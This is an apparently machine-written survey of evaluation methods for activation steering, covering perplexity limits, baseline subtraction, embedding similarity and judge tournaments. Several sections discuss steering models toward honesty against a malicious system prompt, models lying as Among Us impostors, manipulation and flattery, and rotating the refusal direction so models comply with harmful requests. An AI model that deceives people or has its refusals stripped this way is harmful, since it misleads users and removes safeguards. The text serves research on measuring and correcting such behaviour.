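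The matched baseline helps in this case because the unsteered answers would average about 0.98, so a score of 0.64 is clearly too low. But the baseline can still favor the wrong intervention when the change is smaller. If one vector makes answers slightly vague and gives a score of 0.80, while another adds concrete detail and gives 1.20, the vague answers are closer to the baseline.

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* found a similar bias when it compared ways of explaining an AI system's predictions. Explanations built from a fixed template had the lowest perplexity, although they did little to explain why the listed features supported the prediction.

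### Blandness and lost variety in steered and aligned models

Whether this bias matters in practice depends on how often steering makes text vaguer. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared steered and unsteered answers from three models on 11 sets of questions. An LLM judge graded 15 properties of each answer, such as ambiguity and use of evidence. Steered answers were significantly more ambiguous in 94% of the comparisons and more contradictory in 91%. They gave less evidence for their claims in 49% and more in 33%. Perplexity reflected these changes only weakly, and its highest correlation with any of the properties was 0.38.

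Steered answers also contained more metaphors in 76% of the comparisons, so steering doesn't always make writing plain. The grades are fairly rough, because the judge agreed only moderately with the one human annotator on most properties. Still, an answer can become more ambiguous and less well supported without much change in its perplexity.

Steering can also make a model's responses more alike. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, steered two OLMo models toward toxicity, sycophancy and two kinds of false or unsupported claims. They measured variety within each response by its vocabulary, and variety across responses by how well the whole set could be compressed. As steering strength rose, variety across responses fell sharply in seven of eight combinations of model and behavior. Scores for individual responses can't measure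 this loss. Variety within single responses fell less, and for two of the behaviors it hardly changed.

In contrast, *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), which used steering to generate text in languages with little training data, found that steering generally made the output more varied when the prompt contained no examples. The effect was strongest in smaller models. One possible reason for the difference is that these models' output was repetitive before steering, so it had more room to improve. Macocco and colleagues found that responses became more alike when steering successfully added a concept, but some of that similarity is unavoidable when every response has to be about the same thing, such as carrots.

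The reference model may itself favor typical wording. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that human raters tend to favor responses that are likely under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training on such ratings passes this preference to the model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study of models trained this way, where all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions in one benchmark. An aligned chat model will therefore probably penalize vivid wording more than a base model would.

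However, models do not always lose variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models were more varied than the text they were supposed to imitate. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the loss of variety to the KL penalty in preference training, and restores some of it by weighting the penalty's entropy and cross-entropy terms separately.

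### Subtracting the probability without the prompt

Chatbot researchers met this problem long before activation steering. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on film subtitles and examined its most probable replies. For "How old are you?", the top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 per token. "I'm fine" scored −1.06 and "Twenty-five" scored −1.64.

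Their remedy was to subtract the probability that the reply has without the message:

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

Here S is the message, T is the reply, and λ sets how strongly to penalize replies that are probable anyway. With λ = 1, the score measures how much the message raises the probability of the reply. By Bayes' theorem, this is also how much the reply raises the probability of the message. "Twenty-five" suggests that someone asked about age, but "I don't know" could follow almost any question.

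The table below shows this calculation in nats per token. The first two values in the "with the question" column are from Li and colleagues, and the other values are invented.

| Reply to "How old are you?" | Cost with the question | Cost without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| "Twenty-five." | 1.64 | 3.50 | 1.86 |
| "Long." | 5.00 | 7.50 | 2.50 |

The specific answer now beats the generic one by a wide margin. (The last row shows a problem discussed below.)

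Li and colleagues found that four stock phrases made up 32% of the original model's replies to film dialogue. When they used the formula to choose replies, the output became much more varied, and the ratio of different words to all words more than tripled. In a separate test on Twitter conversations, human raters slightly preferred replies from a related method, which scores how well the reply predicts the message. But the raters had been told to prefer specific replies, so their preference is weak evidence of naturalness.

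A steering study can compute the same difference by running the reference model twice on each response, once with the user's question and once without. With Herbster and colleagues' formula, the system prompt should stay in place both times so that the difference reflects only the effect of the question. Both runs should also score the same tokens.

Removing the question may leave the reference model with an oddly formatted input, so an alternative is to replace the question with an unrelated one from the same test. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea. Its metrics compare a response with a reference text on the same task, and some also compare it with a reference text from an unrelated task. Generic content tends to match both texts, so it adds little to the score.

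Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, tested the subtraction on 20 passages of fiction. A professional writer on their team replaced specific choices in each passage with formulaic ones, and a base model scored both versions with and without the preceding text. When the preceding text was included, the formulaic version had the lower cross-entropy in six of the 20 pairs, including four of the eight in English. But including that text reduced cross-entropy more for the original in every pair. In a passage by Brandon Sanderson, for example, the original had a cross-entropy of 3.81 bits per token in context and the formulaic version 3.21, but the context had lowered the original's by 0.72 bits and the formulaic version's by only 0.29.

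This is encouraging, but the test was small and probably too easy. The writer deliberately weakened each passage's connection to its context, and the difference measures that connection. Some originals are by famous novelists such as Stephen King, so the model may have seen them in training, right after the same preceding text. That would make the context look more helpful than it is.

### Where the correction fails

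The correction can reward odd text. In the table, "Long" gets the highest difference because it is very unlikely without the question and somewhat less unlikely with it. The probabilities are invented, but "Long" was among the top answers to this question from one of Li and colleagues' corrected models. They also found that the subtraction penalizes fluent text and can lead to ungrammatical replies.

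A smaller λ helps. At 0.5 the order is sensible, with "Twenty-five" scoring 0.11, "I don't know" −0.29 and "Long" −1.25. Li and colleagues also limited the subtraction to the first few words of each reply, because those words largely determine the rest and the grammatical errors tended to come later.

With λ = 1, the difference also stops measuring fluency. If a misspelled word has a surprisal of 8 nats both with and without the question, it adds nothing to the difference. Xu and colleagues point out that writing style can also distort methods that use token probabilities. Earlier researchers therefore rewrote all texts in a common style first, but that would erase much of the damage a steering study looks for. The corrected score is useful only alongside the ordinary one.

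An evasive answer can still improve its score by repeating words from the prompt. When Macocco and colleagues told an unsteered model to "Tell a secret", it replied, "I don't have secrets to share." The prompt makes the word "secrets" much more likely, so this refusal would get a better corrected score than "I can't help with that", although neither tells a secret.

The correction also does little for vivid writing when the prompt is open-ended. "Tell a story" makes "Once" more likely but hardly affects "velvety", so the rabbit sentence would get no credit for its best details. Zou and Xu avoided this problem by giving the model a long stretch of the story as context, which most steering prompts don't provide. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) instead scores originality as the negative log-probability of the response given the prompt, and adds a second term for how well the response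 predicts the prompt. But this originality term is the response's total cross-entropy, so rewarding it would also reward text that steering had broken.

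## Using the score to limit the strength of an intervention

Researchers steering a model usually want the largest intended effect they can get without degrading the text. The score can help them find where degradation begins, but it works better as a limit than as a goal to optimize.

### Raising the strength step by step

Researchers usually run a sweep, generating responses to the same prompts at a series of strengths and plotting the intended effect alongside a measure of quality, as Herbster and colleagues did with cross-entropy and a matched baseline. Researchers then choose the strength with the largest effect among those where the text is still good.

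The right range of strengths differs greatly between models. On one task, *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* searched coefficients from 5 to 40 for a Llama model and from 200 to 800 for a Qwen model of similar size. The right strength also depends on how often the software applies the vector. *A Coin Flip Per Token* steered only a random share of tokens, and the best strength tended to rise as that share fell.

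The effect of steering often peaks partway through a sweep of strengths. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and had automated evaluators grade the responses. For most traits, the effect rose at low strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell sharply throughout. For these traits, more strength past the peak reduces both the effect and the quality, so a quality limit matters mainly below the peak. A minority of traits, mostly formatting and style traits, kept benefiting from more strength.

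*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar pattern for the probabilities of single tokens. As strength increases, tokens unrelated to the target concept peak in probability and then decline, while most target tokens are still becoming more likely. Eventually the probability collapses onto a few tokens, so the useful range lies before this point. The collapse also lowers entropy, which can improve the cross-entropy even as the text breaks down.

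### Three stopping rules

The simplest rule is a fixed limit, such as a perplexity of 9, but perplexity differs between models even without steering. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026), four models continued news articles, and their mean perplexity without steering ranged from 5.80 for a Ministral model to 9.76 for a small Llama. A limit of 9 would reject the unsteered Llama model but let the Ministral model's perplexity rise by 55%.

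Limiting the rise over the baseline avoids this problem. *LocUS* (2026), which introduces a steering method, allows a strength only if perplexity is at most twice the unsteered value, a rise of 0.69 nats per token. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, must also stay at or above 99% of its normal level. The steered model itself computes the perplexity, on the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia articles, so the rule doesn't check the text the model writes.

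Luikham reports an unsteered perplexity of 4.81 on Wikipedia text, so such a rule would set the limit at 9.62. A fabrication vector built from prompt tokens had a perplexity of 7.28 at strength −1 and 13.85 at −1.5, so −1 would be the strongest permitted setting of those tested. The vector built from response tokens would be limited to −0.5, which may be too strict, since the judge still gave full marks for coherence at −1.

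For generated text, on the other hand, a doubling is far too generous, since Pletenev found loops at only 15% above the baseline.

The third rule is to keep the score within a band around the baseline, since a very low score can also be a warning. But this can go wrong if researchers pick the strongest setting inside the band. In Pletenev's sweep, perplexity fell well below the baseline before it rose above it, so a band of 15% either way would reject strengths of 0.2 and 0.4 but accept 0.6, where the loops appeared. Stopping at the first strength that leaves the band would avoid this, but it would also reject formal text that may simply be more predictable. To set the band's width, researchers could generate a second set of responses from the unsteered model and measure how much the average changes by chance.

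Researchers can also limit the strength before generating text. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) computes, for each token, the largest strength that keeps the activation within the range seen in examples of the target behavior. This avoids comparing finished responses at different strengths, but it doesn't measure how the responses read.

### What happens as more layers are steered

Steering several layers at once is another way to increase the size of an intervention. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) steered up to five of the 32 layers in two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Aya. The models answered yes-or-no questions about six traits, such as a desire to create allies. Steering was meant to raise the probability of the answer that fits the trait. Each model then explained its answer in 200 tokens,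 and GPT-2-medium scored the explanation.

They compared several ways of choosing the layers. An earlier method ranks layers once for each trait. Another uses the layers with the largest average effect across all questions. A third uses the layers with the largest effects on each individual question, which requires knowing the right answers, and a fourth predicts those layers from the prompt. The table below gives the average change in perplexity for the allies trait in Llama, the worst case, with the vector at full strength in every chosen layer. The average covers the 44 questions on which the unsteered model did not already give the right answer a probability close to 1.

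| Layers steered | Earlier ranking | Best on average | Best for each question | Predicted for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| 2 | +1 | +7 | +8 | +4 |
| 3 | +3 | +180 | +88 | +82 |
| 4 | +3 | +810 | +457 | +264 |
| 5 | +10 | +810 | +792 | +76 |

With two layers, perplexity hardly changes. From three layers on, it rises steeply for every method except the earlier ranking. Average increases above 100 come from collapsed explanations, which Nelwan and Wicaksono define as those whose perplexity rose by more than 100. They counted 942 collapsed explanations, 915 of them for this one trait in Llama. Aya had only one. Many of the collapsed outputs were repetitive but still had high perplexity, like some of Pletenev's.

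The total size of the change seems to matter more than the number of layers. When the researchers divided the strength by the square root of the number of layers, no average in this case rose by more than 13 points, even with five layers.

Whether a perplexity limit would have helped depends on how the layers were chosen. With the layers that were best on average, the effect over all 100 questions was +9.1 percentage points for one layer, +8.0 for two and −0.6 for three, so monitoring the effect alone would have been enough to stop in time. With layers chosen for each question, the probability of the right answer rose from 96.4% with two layers to 98.1% with three while some explanations were already collapsing, and only a check on the text would have caught the collapse.

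Stable perplexity can also mean that steering has too little effect. With the earlier ranking, perplexity stayed within 10 points of the baseline in the table, but the steering effect with three layers was 25.0 points, compared with 39.1 for the layers that were best on average. On three of Aya's six traits, steering with the earlier ranking made the intended answer less likely.

A limit only on increases in perplexity would have missed some of the worst failures. When Nelwan and Wicaksono steered all 32 layers of Llama at full strength, the conscientiousness vector lowered the probability of the intended answer by 31.6 points, but it also lowered perplexity by 17. The vector for a trait about Christian belief lowered the probability by 11.9 points and perplexity by 9.4. Steering for the other four traits produced collapsed text or an enormous rise in perplexity.

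### Perplexity across rotation angles

Some interventions have a setting that doesn't run from weak to strong. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates the activations to a chosen angle within a fixed plane. One direction in the plane corresponds to refusing requests, so a full turn takes a model from refusal to compliance and back. A sweep can't stop at the first angle that damages the text, because later angles may work well. Vu and Nguyen therefore tested every 10 degrees and computed the text's perplexity under the unsteered model each time.

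Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters wrote coherent text at every rotation angle. The two 3-billion-parameter models had unstable perplexity. The small Qwen model's perplexity was well above the baseline over more than half the circle, and much of its text there was incoherent. The small Llama model also often wrote incoherent text, with refusals in various languages, but its perplexity stayed closer to the baseline. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations that already point toward refusal, generally kept perplexity lower and closer to the baseline.

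Perplexity fell below the baseline at angles where the models complied with harmful requests. Vu and Nguyen suggest that safety training makes refusals likely at the start of a response but leaves the harmful text, learned earlier, more probable overall. Response length may also affect the score, because their formula joins the prompt and the response. It therefore seems to include the prompt's tokens, which make up a larger share when the response is a short refusal. Under either explanation, a low score here reflects the intended change, and a two-sided band would have excluded the angles where steering worked.

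### When a few outputs drive the average

One model or a few responses can sharply raise an average. Ardoin and colleagues steered models with random vectors to leave a hidden signature in their text. The table below gives mean perplexity on everyday questions that call for simple explanations.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 8.12 | 17.99 | +122% |
| Llama 8B | 6.92 | 7.26 | +5% |
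| Llama 3B | 5.79 | 5.79 | 0% |
| Llama 1B | 8.49 | 6.85 | −19% |

The average change is about 27%, but Ministral accounts for the increase, so the average is weak evidence that steering generally made the text less natural. Without Ministral, the average is −5%, and the median of all four changes is about 2.5%.

Ardoin and colleagues read some of Ministral's output and found no disruption of meaning to match the spike. That assessment may be slightly too generous, since Ministral's answers also scored lower on a separate quality classifier after steering (0.48, down from 0.55), and its MMLU accuracy fell by about 6%, compared with at most 2% for the Llama models. Each figure in the table is an average over 100 texts and five random vectors. Some vectors did more damage than others, so one bad vector might explain much of the spike.

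The same problem occurs within a single setting. Across all the collapsed explanations in Nelwan and Wicaksono's worst case, the median rise in perplexity was 810 points. If perplexity rose by that much for 10 of the 44 explanations and stayed the same for the rest, the average would rise by 184, close to the +180 in the table for three layers. So an average of +180 probably means that about a quarter of the explanations collapsed and the rest stayed nearly normal, rather than that they all got much worse.

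Averaging across traits makes this harder to see. With four layers, the method that did best on average raised perplexity by 143 points over the six Llama traits, and the allies trait alone accounts for about 135 of those.

Three figures together give a better picture than the mean:

- The median shows what happened to a typical response. It hardly moves when a quarter of the outputs collapse, so it needs the second figure beside it.

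- The share of collapsed outputs shows how often steering fails badly. The definition should include loops and empty responses as well as very high perplexity. Finding no collapse in 100 responses is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

- The paired difference compares the steered and unsteered responses to each prompt, which removes the variation between prompts.

Suppose cross-entropy has a standard deviation of 0.30 nats across 100 prompts, both with and without steering, and steering raises the mean by 0.06. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14, so the rise could be chance. But each prompt has a score with and without steering, and if the differences between these paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the interval is 0.03 to 0.09 and the rise is clear. When a few collapsed outputs dominate the differences,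 resampling the prompts (a bootstrap) gives a more reliable interval than calculating it from the standard deviation.

### Selecting or training on the score

So far, researchers have chosen settings for their effect and used the score as a check. Letting a search optimize the score is riskier. The unsteered model already meets any limit set relative to its own baseline, so a search that only minimizes the change in the score will select a strength of zero. A search that minimizes the score itself can push it below that baseline by making the text bland or repetitive.

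Combining the score with the effect doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose a search maximizes the effect divided by the rise in cross-entropy. If strengths of 1, 2 and 4 give effects of 10, 20 and 40 points and rises of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.80 nats, the ratios are 200, 100 and 50. The search would pick the weakest strength, and an even weaker one would have a higher ratio. This happens whenever the effect grows in proportion to strength and the rise in cross-entropy grows with the square of strength. Luikham's perplexities on Wikipedia text roughly fit that pattern for cross-entropy.

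A limit is safer because the search gains nothing by going further below it. Nelwan and Wicaksono found some evidence for this when they simulated different rules for choosing the number of layers, using effects and perplexities they had already recorded. The table below gives averages over all 2,400 test cases.

| Rule | Effect (percentage points) | Change in perplexity | Collapsed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
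| Always three layers | 8.62 | +3.16 | 5 |
| Largest effect | 9.10 | +4.70 | 8 |
| Rule that also reads perplexity | 9.05 | +1.88 | 0 |

Using perplexity to limit the intervention's strength eliminated every collapse and preserved almost all of the effect. But the absence of collapses is partly a result of the method, because the rule used the same measure that defined a collapse. Repetitive loops with low perplexity would not have counted as collapses. A stronger test would compare the chosen outputs on a measure not used to choose them, such as human ratings.

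Choosing the best-scoring of many settings also favors those that scored well by chance. Hundia and colleagues compared 110 combinations of layer and strength. Suppose all of them truly raised cross-entropy by 0.20 nats, and each measured average had a standard error of 0.03. The best-scoring combination would then show a rise of only about 0.12 and would pass a limit of 0.15 that none should pass. Measuring the chosen setting again on new prompts would reveal the error. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this precaution by building a preliminary vector from 180 samples, choosing the strength on another 120 and keeping the test data separate. *LocUS* likewise uses different Wikipedia articles for choosing settings and for reporting results.

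Testing the chosen setting on new prompts corrects only for the possibility that it scored well by chance. If it scored well because its text is bland, it will score just as well on the new prompts.

Training a steering vector on the score would put more optimization pressure on it than choosing among a hundred settings, because training can adjust thousands of numbers. As in reinforcement learning, a penalty on cross-entropy alone would reward predictable text. The full KL divergence avoids that but still favors weak effects, since it is lowest when the vector does nothing. If training aimed for the baseline score instead, a response could reach a normal average by mixing very improbable phrases with repeated text, so training would also need a separate penalty for repetition.

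## Checking the score against embedding similarity and pairwise comparison

A search that relies on one score can exploit that score's weaknesses, so researchers need other measures that fail in different ways. Herbster and colleagues used four measures: grades from an LLM judge, reference cross-entropy, similarity to the unsteered model's good answers, and a tournament in which the judge chose between pairs of responses. They conclude that the last three independently confirm the judge's grades. The measures mostly agree for one of their two models, but they are less independent than this conclusion suggests.

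### How the experiment worked

The researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B (80 layers) and Qwen3.6-27B (64 layers) toward honesty and toward compassion. A malicious system prompt suppressed each trait, and steering had to restore it. The two baselines are the unsteered model's responses under the aligned prompt and under the malicious prompt.

To build each steering vector, they had the model answer 50 training prompts under both kinds of system prompt and averaged the activations over each response. They then trained a classifier to find the flat boundary that best separates the aligned averages from the malicious ones. The vector points straight across this boundary, and its length is the distance between the centers of the two groups in that direction. They used it in three ways:

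- Uniform steering adds the same multiple of the vector to every token's activations.

- Target steering changes only tokens on the malicious side of the boundary and moves them all to one chosen position on the aligned side.

- Mirror steering also leaves aligned tokens alone, but it reflects each of the others across the boundary, so the most misaligned tokens move furthest.

The test set had 112 honesty scenarios and 40 emotionally difficult prompts for compassion. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, graded every response from 0 to 100 on the trait and, separately, on coherence. For honesty, it also received the facts the response should disclose, so leaving them out counted as dishonest. The table below gives the trait grade followed by the coherence grade, with each steering method at its best layer and strength.

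| Model and trait | Aligned baseline | Malicious baseline | Uniform | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 93 / 95 | 24 / 94 | 75 / 89 | 77 / 87 | 62 / 89 |
| Llama, compassion | 81 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 78 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 71 / 95 |
| Qwen, honesty | 94 / 95 | 31 / 94 | 80 / 93 | 66 / 92 | 54 / 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | 83 / 95 | 20 / 91 | 71 / 95 | 77 / 95 | 78 / 95 |

Steering restored most of the compassion but less of the honesty. Mirror steering on Qwen recovered only 23 of the 63 points between the malicious and aligned honesty grades.

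The honesty vector also worked outside these scenarios. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, Llama's share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. In the game Among Us, where impostors lie to the other players, steering the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from about 49% to 95% with target steering and 80% with mirror steering.

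A game's result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, so this is good evidence that the model's behavior changed. Herbster and colleagues attribute the change to honesty because, they write, these two methods cause no measurable loss of ability. But target steering toward honesty also lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, by 16 points, so some of the impostors' extra losses may come from playing badly. Mirror steering lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, which makes its 80% more convincing.

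### Similarity to the aligned responses

An embedding model converts a text into a vector that represents its meaning. The usual way to compare two such vectors is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Herbster and colleagues compared steered responses with those of the aligned baseline. For compassion, they used one embedding per response, because a compassionate tone builds up over the whole text. For honesty, they compared individual sentences, because a response can contain both true and false statements.

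Precision (P) is the average similarity between each steered sentence and its most similar aligned sentence. Recall (R) is the average similarity between each aligned sentence and its most similar steered sentence. The final score, F1, is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the aligned response has three sentences, which admit missing a security flaw, explain the consequences and propose a fix. The steered response contains only an admission, whose similarity to those sentences is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Precision is 0.9, but recall is the average of all three, 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.64. Recall is low because the steered response leaves out the consequences and the fix.

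On Llama, similarity was highest around layers 23 to 26 for honesty and around layer 29 for compassion. The researchers had chosen layers 26 and 29 based on the judge's grades. On Qwen, similarity peaked between about layers 30 and 40, and the chosen layer was 32. These results support the choice of layers without relying on the judge. At the best layers, steered responses were also much closer to the aligned baseline than malicious responses were.

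Similarity is less useful for judging whether the text reads well. Suppose the steered response in the example also has an irrelevant sentence whose best match is 0.3. Precision is then 0.6 and F1 is 0.55. If the model repeats its admission nine more times, precision rises to 0.85, recall stays the same, and F1 rises to 0.63. Repetition can therefore improve this score, as it can improve cross-entropy.

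A high cosine similarity can also be misleading. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) steered a small Gemma model away from manipulation and flattery. Responses of the same type, such as all the steered responses to one kind of prompt, had an average cosine similarity between 0.95 and 0.99. This held for every type, even though the responses answered different questions or discussed different poems. A similarity of 0.95 to a good answer would therefore mean little with that embedding model. A useful baseline is the similarity between two aligned responses sampled separately for the same prompt, since even those would not match perfectly.

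In the same study, steered responses were closer to the honest ones than to the manipulative or flattering ones. But when the prompt already asked for objectivity, steering shortened comments on poems from an average of 593 characters to 350. The variety of word sequences also fell, from 6.67 to 5.85 on an entropy measure, although shorter text probably explains part of this.

### A tournament between steering strengths

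Absolute grades depend on how a judge uses the scale. To check whether this had determined their results, Herbster and colleagues showed the same judge two responses to the same prompt and asked which was better, considering both the trait and coherence. They ran these comparisons as tournaments, each with five to seven steering strengths at the best layer, plus the aligned and malicious baselines.

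They converted the results into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. As *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) explains, this gives each competitor a score θ and sets the probability that competitor i beats competitor j to

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes fitting the scores by searching for the values that give the observed results the lowest cross-entropy.

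If a strength of 3 beats a strength of 1 on 30 of 40 prompts, the odds are three to one and the scores differ by ln 3, or 1.10. On the Elo scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, the gap is 191 points. If the weaker setting also has three-to-one odds against the malicious baseline, the odds multiply to nine to one, and the model predicts that the stronger setting will beat that baseline 90% of the time.

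To estimate uncertainty, the researchers randomly resampled the match results 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ratings each time. They reported the range that contained the middle 95% of each competitor's ratings. These intervals may be too narrow, because matches on the same prompt are related. If all 36 pairs of the nine competitors met on each of the 40 compassion prompts, there would be 1,440 matches but only 40 prompts. Resampling whole prompts would account for the relation between matches.

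Running more comparisons doesn't remove a bias that affects all of them. One common bias is favoring whichever response comes first. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open-weight models judge pairs in both orders, and 55.4% of verdicts changed when the order did. Random errors alone cannot explain a rate this high. If a judge independently picks the better response with probability p each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

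Herbster and colleagues randomized the order of each pair, which stops position from consistently favoring one strength but brings the ratings closer together. Suppose one setting would win 90% of matches on content, but position alone decides half of them. It then wins only 70%, and the gap falls from 382 Elo points to 147. The ranking stays the same, but the sizes of the gaps do not mean much. In *Self-Improving Model Steering*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead had their judge compare each pair in both orders before fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which shows where the verdict changes with the order.

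Length can matter even more. In another of their tests, steering a Llama model raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo only from 3.35% to 4.00%. With a statistical adjustment for length, the increase was from 2.86% to 11.89%. Herbster and colleagues describe no such adjustment for their tournament, although strong uniform steering toward compassion nearly tripled the length of Llama's responses.

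Whether a comparison helps a judge depends on the judge and the task. Eshuijs and colleagues asked judges to grade a response for manipulation, either alone or next to a more honest alternative. They measured the chance that a manipulative response gets a higher manipulation grade than an honest one. Seeing the alternative raised this chance from 0.85 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1 but lowered it from 0.81 to 0.73 for the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. It also made GPT-4.1 slightly worse at detecting flattery, which the model already detected well without the alternative.

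Another limit of a tournament between steered responses is that one will win even if all are poor, so the unsteered model is an important opponent. Herbster and colleagues compared steered responses with the unsteered model's on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions on which a win rate of 50% means no loss of quality. When they steered Llama away from toxic language, uniform steering at a strength of 3 received a coherence grade of 90.5 but won only 6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The two tests used nearby layers rather than the same one, and the AlpacaEval judge considered the whole answer, not just its fluency. Even so, a gap this large suggests that steering can get good coherence grades on one set of prompts while seriously damaging responses to others.

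### Agreement on Llama

On Llama, the tournament ranked the strengths in nearly the same order as the judge's grades. Cross-entropy was lowest near the chosen strengths for target and mirror steering on both traits, and for uniform steering toward compassion. For uniform steering toward honesty, however, the judge's grades favored a strength of 4 out of a maximum of 5, but cross-entropy rose at the higher strengths.

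The evidence is weaker for honesty than for compassion. For compassion, the chosen strengths lie inside the tested ranges, so cross-entropy falls and then rises. For honesty, the chosen strengths for target and mirror steering are the highest tested (36 and 4). If cross-entropy was lowest there, it might have kept falling at higher strengths. In that case, the result shows only that both measures improved over the tested range, not that they agree on the best strength.

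Herbster and colleagues also write that embedding similarity and cross-entropy identify the same best layers. Their appendix doesn't support this, because it compares cross-entropy only across strengths, not layers. For Qwen, they report testing every strength at layer 32. Similarity therefore supports the choice of layer, while cross-entropy and the tournament support the choice of strength. Checking the claim would require scoring responses from every layer at a fixed strength to see where cross-entropy is lowest.

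The rise in cross-entropy under uniform honesty steering may reflect real damage, since this method also lowered Llama's MMLU score by about 13 points. But target steering toward honesty lowered the score even more, even though its cross-entropy was near its lowest value at the same strength. Low cross-entropy on the test scenarios therefore does not show that the model's other abilities are intact.

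### Disagreement on Qwen

On Qwen, cross-entropy stayed well above the aligned baseline for target and mirror steering on both traits. For uniform steering, it rose further as strength increased. Yet at the chosen settings the judge gave coherence grades of 92 to 95, almost the same as the aligned baseline's 95. The two measures therefore disagree about whether steering made the text much less natural or did almost no harm.

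For honesty, much of the difference probably comes from what the responses say. Honesty reached only 66 with target steering and 54 with mirror steering, so many responses still hid something, and evasions score badly under the truthful prompt even when they are well written. The steered responses had a cross-entropy close to that of the malicious baseline.

This explanation works less well for compassion, where the two methods almost restored the trait. Cross-entropy fell as strength increased but remained high. One possible reason is that the steered responses opened in a different style, since they were far shorter than Qwen's aligned responses, which averaged several hundred tokens. The score covers only the first 50 tokens, where such a difference would matter most. Another is that the steered text had become slightly unnatural in ways the judge missed. Reading the most improbable tokens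 would help decide between these explanations.

### How independent the measures are

The tournament shows that the ranking of steering strengths does not depend on the 0–100 scale. But the same judge also assigned the grades, so if it misses a kind of damage or overrates a compassionate tone, both tests will probably be wrong in the same way. The judge also gave one verdict on the trait and coherence together, so a more honest response could win despite being less fluent. To measure naturalness, researchers could ask a judge from a different developer to compare fluency alone.

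Embedding similarity and cross-entropy don't use the judge, but both measure closeness to the aligned model. Fluent but dishonest text therefore scores worse on both, so in this experiment the measures of naturalness also partly measure alignment.

The cross-entropy curve may be lowest well past the point where fluency begins to suffer. As steering increases, greater honesty makes responses more probable under the truthful prompt, while damage to the writing makes them less probable. If greater honesty lowers cross-entropy by 0.20 nats and damage raises it by 0.10, the score improves even though the text reads worse. The curve stops falling only when further damage offsets the further gain from honesty.

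Scoring each response under both the aligned and the malicious prompt would help separate the effects. A fluent admission should be probable under the aligned prompt and improbable under the malicious one. A fluent lie should show the opposite pattern. Damaged text should be improbable under both, unless it is repetitive.

The likelihood score's 50-token window also prevents it from detecting problems that develop over a longer conversation. Herbster and colleagues ran ten-turn conversations in which an unsteered copy of the model played a distressed user. Under uniform steering toward compassion, the share of repeated four-token sequences within Llama's responses rose from about 0.04 to about 0.18 by the end. It rose less with target steering and stayed stable with mirror steering. The judge's coherence grades fell over the ten turns, so they could serve as a warning where the likelihood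 score could not.

Embeddings can help detect repetition if researchers compare a response with the model's own earlier text. The same experiment counted a sentence as reused if its cosine similarity to any sentence from an earlier turn was above 0.8. This can also catch paraphrases, which counts of repeated tokens often miss. Some reuse is normal in a long conversation, so the researchers compared it with reuse in the unsteered baselines.

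### Do judges prefer probable text?

The judge and the cross-entropy score would also be less independent if judges gave better grades to text to which language models assign high probability. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on Chatbot Arena, using 33,000 dialogues in which people had compared two models' responses. They computed the difference in perplexity between the two responses under the judge model, then compared how often the judge and the human voters preferred each response as this difference varied.

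Low-perplexity text may simply be better, so the judges' preferences need to be compared with those of human voters. Four of the six models in the main test favored low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. Their preference was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the responses. Later Llama models also showed this preference. GPT-4 favored its own responses more strongly than the other judges favored theirs, but its perplexities were unavailable, so its preference may have another cause.

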